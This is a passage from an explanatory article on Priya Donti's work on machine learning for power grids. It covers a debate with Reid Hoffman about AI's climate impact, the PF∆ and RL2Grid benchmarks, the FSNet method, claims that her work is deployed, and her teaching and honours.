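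Hoffman conceded that AI's electricity demand was a reasonable worry. El Kaliouby had quoted US Department of Energy figures showing that data centres used 4.4 percent of the country's electricity, a share projected to reach 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. But Hoffman pointed out that Microsoft, Google and Amazon had promised clean power for their new data centres and were investing in energy companies. New sources such as advanced geothermal plants must reach a large scale to compete with coal and gas on price. If data centres pay for that growth, everyone else can then buy cheaper clean power. He also expected AI to cut waste in homes and on the grid, and to speed up research on fusion power and on materials that capture carbon.

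Recent analyses estimate that wider use of AI could help cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 10 percent by 2030. By comparison, emissions from large cloud data centres would amount to only 1 to 2 percent of today's global total even if they grew tenfold from the level given in the 2022 paper.

When el Kaliouby asked Donti whether AI was a platinum bullet, she said no. She accepted many of the same uses, including better forecasts, more efficient buildings and faster science, but not that AI would solve climate change. Her distinction between kinds of AI also weakens the comparison between savings and computing emissions, because if most of the 5 to 10 percent savings would come from small, specialised programs, the world could achieve them without most of the new data centres.

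The estimate itself is also open to doubt. Donti and her co-authors warned in 2022 that the only overall figures then available came from companies that sold machine learning and had not disclosed all their methods. The savings AI could bring also depend on people adopting it. Donti told Masters of Scale that grid operators can test a new forecast by running it next to the old one, but have no exact digital copy of the grid for testing a new way of controlling it.

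Hoffman's argument about clean power is harder for Donti to dismiss because it does not depend on what the data centres compute. A company that pays for the first large geothermal plants could help the climate even if its chatbot does nothing for it. But the companies would have to keep their promises and add clean power that nobody would otherwise have built. If they buy wind and solar power that would have replaced coal elsewhere, the coal plants stay open longer.

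Hoffman's hopes for research are also relevant to Donti's claim about investment. If large general-purpose models helped scientists develop practical fusion power or a much cheaper way to capture carbon, the benefit could exceed that of better grid software. Hoffman presented this as a hope and gave no example of a discovery that had already cut emissions. The uses Donti prefers have less potential, but engineers can build many of them with existing methods.

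## The MIT appointment, research group and current roles

Donti joined MIT in September 2023 as an assistant professor, with positions in both EECS and LIDS. She holds the Silverman (1968) Family Career Development Professorship, a named chair for junior faculty. She told MIT that she expected to find people there who cared about how their work affects society, not only about publications and citation counts. She also valued the chance to work on technology that may take much longer than a year to produce results.

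MIT EECS described Donti as an assistant professor in October 2025. The heading of a National Grid event page lists her as an associate professor, but this is probably a mistake, since the biography directly below it says assistant professor. She also remains a chair of Climate Change AI.

### Private data and synthetic grids

Besides new algorithms, Donti's group at MIT publishes test problems for other researchers, because real training examples from power grids are hard to get. Companies treat much of the data as proprietary, and operators withhold some of it for security reasons. Researchers therefore create synthetic data, using model grids and invented demand patterns that obey the same physics. But if each team invents its own data, nobody can tell whether a better result comes from a better method or an easier problem. A benchmark gives everyone the same problems and scoring. Donti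 told MIT that she wants datasets that are "just hard enough to drive progress".

*PF∆* (Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues, 2025), which Donti co-authored, is one such benchmark. It contains 859,800 solved examples of power flow, the calculation of a grid's voltages from known demand and generator settings. Operators need this calculation to check what would happen if a line or power plant failed, which can mean solving thousands of cases every five minutes.

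Existing collections of optimal power flow solutions were a poor substitute because their generators always run near the cheapest settings. To get more variety, Rivera and colleagues shuffled the generators' costs before solving each case. They also varied demand and removed up to two lines or generators. The grids range from 14 to 2,000 nodes, and some cases are on the edge of collapse, where the equations would have no solution if demand rose any further.

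The researchers tested three graph neural networks, which pass information between nodes along the grid's lines. The fastest was about five times as fast as Newton's method, although the networks ran on a graphics processor and Newton's method on an ordinary one. None was nearly as accurate as Newton's method, but Newton's method often found no answer. It solved 95.2 percent of the test cases on a 57-node grid, 65.7 percent on 118 nodes, 43.4 percent on 500 and none on 2,000. It started every case from the same crude guess, with all voltages set to 1, so it would probably fail less often for an operator who could start from a recent solution.

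The networks also performed better on grids with outages when their training data included outages. Training on grids with one missing component improved results on grids with two missing. By November 2026, researchers were working on foundation models for power grids, which are networks meant to handle many grids and tasks. *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow* (2026), a paper on these models, cites PF∆.

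### RL2Grid

Power flow describes a single moment, but an operator's decisions also affect what happens later. A line that stays overloaded may disconnect, shifting its power onto other lines, which may then overload too. Reinforcement learning suits problems like this because a program, called an agent, tries actions in a simulator and learns which lead to high scores over time.

*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for agents that operate power grids. Donti and her MIT colleagues built it with staff from the grid operators RTE in France, National Grid ESO in Britain and 50Hertz in Germany. It runs on Grid2Op, RTE's grid simulator. An agent has to keep a grid working for a month in five-minute steps, making about 8,000 decisions.

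At each step, the agent observes the output of every generator, the demand of every customer group and how close each line is to its capacity. It also observes which lines it cannot reconnect yet because they disconnected recently. In switching tasks, it observes how the grid is connected and how long each line has been overloaded. The agent receives the planned maintenance schedule but no warning of the random outages that simulate events such as storms.

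The agent can disconnect or reconnect a line, or rearrange a substation, where lines, generators and customers meet. Each substation in RL2Grid has two busbars, or common connection points, and the agent can move a component between them. This changes the paths power can take and may relieve an overloaded line. The change costs almost nothing, since an operator only has to throw a switch remotely.

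The tasks are difficult because the agent has so many choices. A substation with four lines, two generators and one customer group has seven components, which can be divided between two busbars in 2⁷ = 128 ways, or 64 if swapping the busbars makes no difference. Marchesini and colleagues use a formula that excludes nine of these, leaving 55. In the larger grids, one substation can have more than 65,000 configurations. The researchers therefore made easier versions of each task. They simulated individual actions for 72 hours, ranked them by how long the grid survived, and gave the agent only the best 50 at the lowest difficulty. The hardest version of one 118-substation grid allows 73,357 actions.

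RL2Grid has 32 switching tasks and seven in which the agent instead changes generator output, cuts back wind and solar power or uses batteries. In both kinds, the agent's reward at each step is

R = αR_survive + βR_overload + ηR_cost

The first term rewards the agent for keeping the grid running. The second is higher when lines have spare capacity and lower when they are overloaded or disconnected. The third subtracts the cost of changing generator output and of energy losses. The weights α, β and η set the balance between the three terms. To compare methods, the researchers report a simpler number, the survival rate, which is the share of the month that passes before the grid fails. The grid fails when supply no longer meets demand or part of the grid is cut off from the rest.

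Marchesini and colleagues tested three widely used algorithms on switching. Deep Q-networks (DQN) estimate the future reward of each action and pick the action with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the probability of each action in small steps. Soft actor-critic (SAC) also rewards the agent for varying its actions, so that it keeps exploring. They then added one of two rules based on what human operators do. Under the idle rule, the agent does nothing while every line is below 95 percent of its capacity. Under the recovery rule, it uses those periods to return the grid to its original layout, one substation at a time.

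The table gives PPO's survival rates at the lowest difficulty.

| Grid | PPO alone | With idle rule | With recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, maintenance | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations, maintenance and random outages | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, maintenance, random outages and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

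PPO with either rule ran the smallest grid for almost the whole month. On the larger grids, no method achieved a survival rate above 0.29, or about nine days, even with only 50 actions. The rules made a large difference. On the smallest grid, the idle rule raised DQN's survival rate from 0.07 to 0.86, which suggests that DQN without the rule had been harming the grid by switching when nothing was wrong. For all three algorithms, the idle rule worked best on that grid, but the recovery rule worked better on the larger ones.

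Changing generator output was harder to learn. PPO, SAC and a third algorithm, TD3, never survived more than a quarter of the month on average. The researchers also tried a version of PPO that adds growing penalties when the agent breaks safety limits. Agents trained this way performed poorly even on the smallest grid and overloaded lines more severely than agents trained without the penalties. The researchers suspect the penalties made the task too hard to learn. This result is discouraging for Donti's wider research because penalties are the usual way to teach an agent about limits.

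The low scores apply to standard algorithms given at most 48 hours of computing. Marchesini and colleagues could not directly test entries from earlier Grid2Op competitions, because those entries used their own inputs and sets of actions. A high score would not show that an agent was ready for a real grid. Real transmission grids can have thousands of nodes, and their operators cannot connect every component to every busbar. Operators must also be sure that the grid would survive the loss of any single component, whereas RL2Grid tests only the outages that happen to occur.

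### FSNet

The group's most important new method deals with the main weakness of DC3, Donti's earlier method for optimal power flow, which could not guarantee a valid schedule. Nguyen and Donti (2025), in *FSNet*, describe a Feasibility-Seeking Neural Network. A neural network first predicts a complete solution s. An optimization algorithm then repairs it by reducing the total violation:

φ(s) = ‖h(s)‖² + ‖max(g(s), 0)‖²

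As in DC3, h contains the equalities and g contains the limits. The formula adds up the squared violations, so φ is zero only when the solution satisfies every equality and limit.

In the earlier example, two generators must supply 100 megawatts, and the second can produce at most 60. If the network predicts 30 and 70, the total is right but the second generator is 10 over its limit, so φ is 100. A gradient step of size 0.25 lowers the second generator to 65. The total is now 5 short and the second generator is 5 over its limit, so φ is 50. The next step raises the first generator to 32.5, which lowers φ to 31.25. Further steps bring the outputs closer to 40 and 60, where φ is zero. DC3 would have kept the total at 100 throughout, whereas FSNet lets it drift temporarily and corrects both kinds of violation together. In practice, Nguyen and Donti use L-BFGS, an algorithm that also estimates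 how the slope is changing and so needs fewer steps.

Like DC3, FSNet trains without solved examples. Training minimizes the objective value of the repaired solution plus a penalty for its distance from the network's prediction. The penalty encourages predictions that need little repair.

The guarantee depends on the shape of φ. Nguyen and Donti assume that the slope changes smoothly and is never too shallow while violations remain (the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition). If a valid solution exists, each gradient step then shrinks φ by at least a fixed proportion. If each step halves φ, for example, 20 steps cut it by a factor of about a million. Without this condition, the repair could stop at a local minimum where φ is still above zero. The equations of a real grid are nonlinear, so the condition may not hold there. MIT News' *A faster problem-solving tool that guarantees feasibility* therefore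 overstates the guarantee by presenting it as one that makes solutions deployable.

Nguyen and Donti tested FSNet on artificial problems with 100 unknowns, 50 equalities and 50 limits. Violations of these constraints were close to zero. On convex problems, where a solver can find the true optimum, FSNet's solutions were on average less than 0.2 percent worse than that optimum. It solved batches of 2,000 convex problems 30 to 1,000 times as fast as conventional solvers, though it again ran on a graphics processor and they ran on an ordinary one. When solving problems one at a time, it was slower than a specialised solver on the simplest class of problems.

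On smooth nonconvex problems, which can have many local optima, FSNet was 85 to 3,000 times as fast as the conventional solver when solving problems in batches and 2.7 to 117 times as fast when solving them one at a time. It also found better solutions than the conventional solver on two of the three problem types. DC3 sometimes failed completely on these problems because Newton's method did not converge.

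MIT News reported in November 2025 that the researchers had also tried FSNet on power grid optimization, but gave no separate figures for it. The researchers still want to reduce FSNet's memory use and try it on more realistic problems. Kyri Baker of the University of Colorado Boulder, who did not work on FSNet but wrote a 2021 paper with Donti, called FSNet an important step towards deep-learning models that satisfy constraints.

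### Claims of deployment

Reports that power companies already use Donti's work concern three different systems. In August 2025, TIME wrote that Britain's national grid operator was using a demand-forecasting model she had developed. The claim rests on TIME's report, which did not name a paper or quote the operator. Donti's own publications list, which stops at 2022, includes one demand-forecasting paper, a 2017 paper on task-based learning whose authors were all at Carnegie Mellon. Donti has worked with National Grid ESO on RL2Grid, so a connection is plausible, but RL2Grid does not forecast demand.

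TIME also said that unspecified parts of the United States were piloting her algorithm for estimating voltages. This is probably the method in "Matrix Completion for Low-Observability Voltage Estimation", a 2019 paper that Donti wrote with five co-authors. Local grids often have too few sensors to measure every voltage. Matrix completion puts the known measurements in a table and fills the gaps by assuming that the rows follow a few shared patterns. If one row is 2 and 4, and a second row with the same pattern starts with 3, the missing number is 6. Donti and her co-authors also used approximate power flow equations to rule out physically impossible answers.

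The third system is an optimizer that accounts for the grid's real physics. MIT reported in October 2025 that it appeared to be ten times as fast as earlier technology and had attracted grid operators' attention, but that nobody had deployed it yet. MIT did not name the method, but the reported speedup is closer to DC3's result on the 57-node grid than to the much larger gains reported for FSNet.

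If these reports are right, the forecast is in use, the voltage estimate is in trials and the optimizer is still in research. That order makes sense, because an operator can ignore a bad forecast or estimate, while an optimizer's mistakes directly affect the generators' settings. Donti told TIME that effort should go into speeding up adoption as well as designing new algorithms, because the power sector already faces these problems.

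### Teaching and honours

In spring 2026, Donti taught the first run of AI for Climate Action with Sara Beery, who works on AI for biodiversity, and Abigail Bodner, who works on climate models. The graduate course, which undergraduates could also take, starts with shared lectures on climate change and machine learning. Donti gave the opening lecture on 2 February and another on cutting emissions a week later. After the shared lectures, students choose one of three tracks. MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *C02 Artificial Intelligence for Climate Action* lists these as biodiversity and environment, power and energy systems, and climate models. In each track, students present and criticise current papers and write a research proposal. Students from all three tracks meet again in later sessions. MIT told students that the course was experimental and its structure might change.

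The news site Vox included Donti in its 2023 Future Perfect 50, a list of people working towards a better future, according to her *Bio & CV*. She also joined the 2023 class of AI2050 Early Career Fellows, as MIT announced in March 2024. AI2050, a programme of Eric and Wendy Schmidt's philanthropic organization, Schmidt Sciences, chose her project on using machine learning to balance grids by controlling batteries and other flexible devices. Its money also helped pay for RL2Grid. In 2025, TIME put her on its TIME100 AI list, citing her grid algorithms, her group's datasets and benchmarks, and Climate Change AI.
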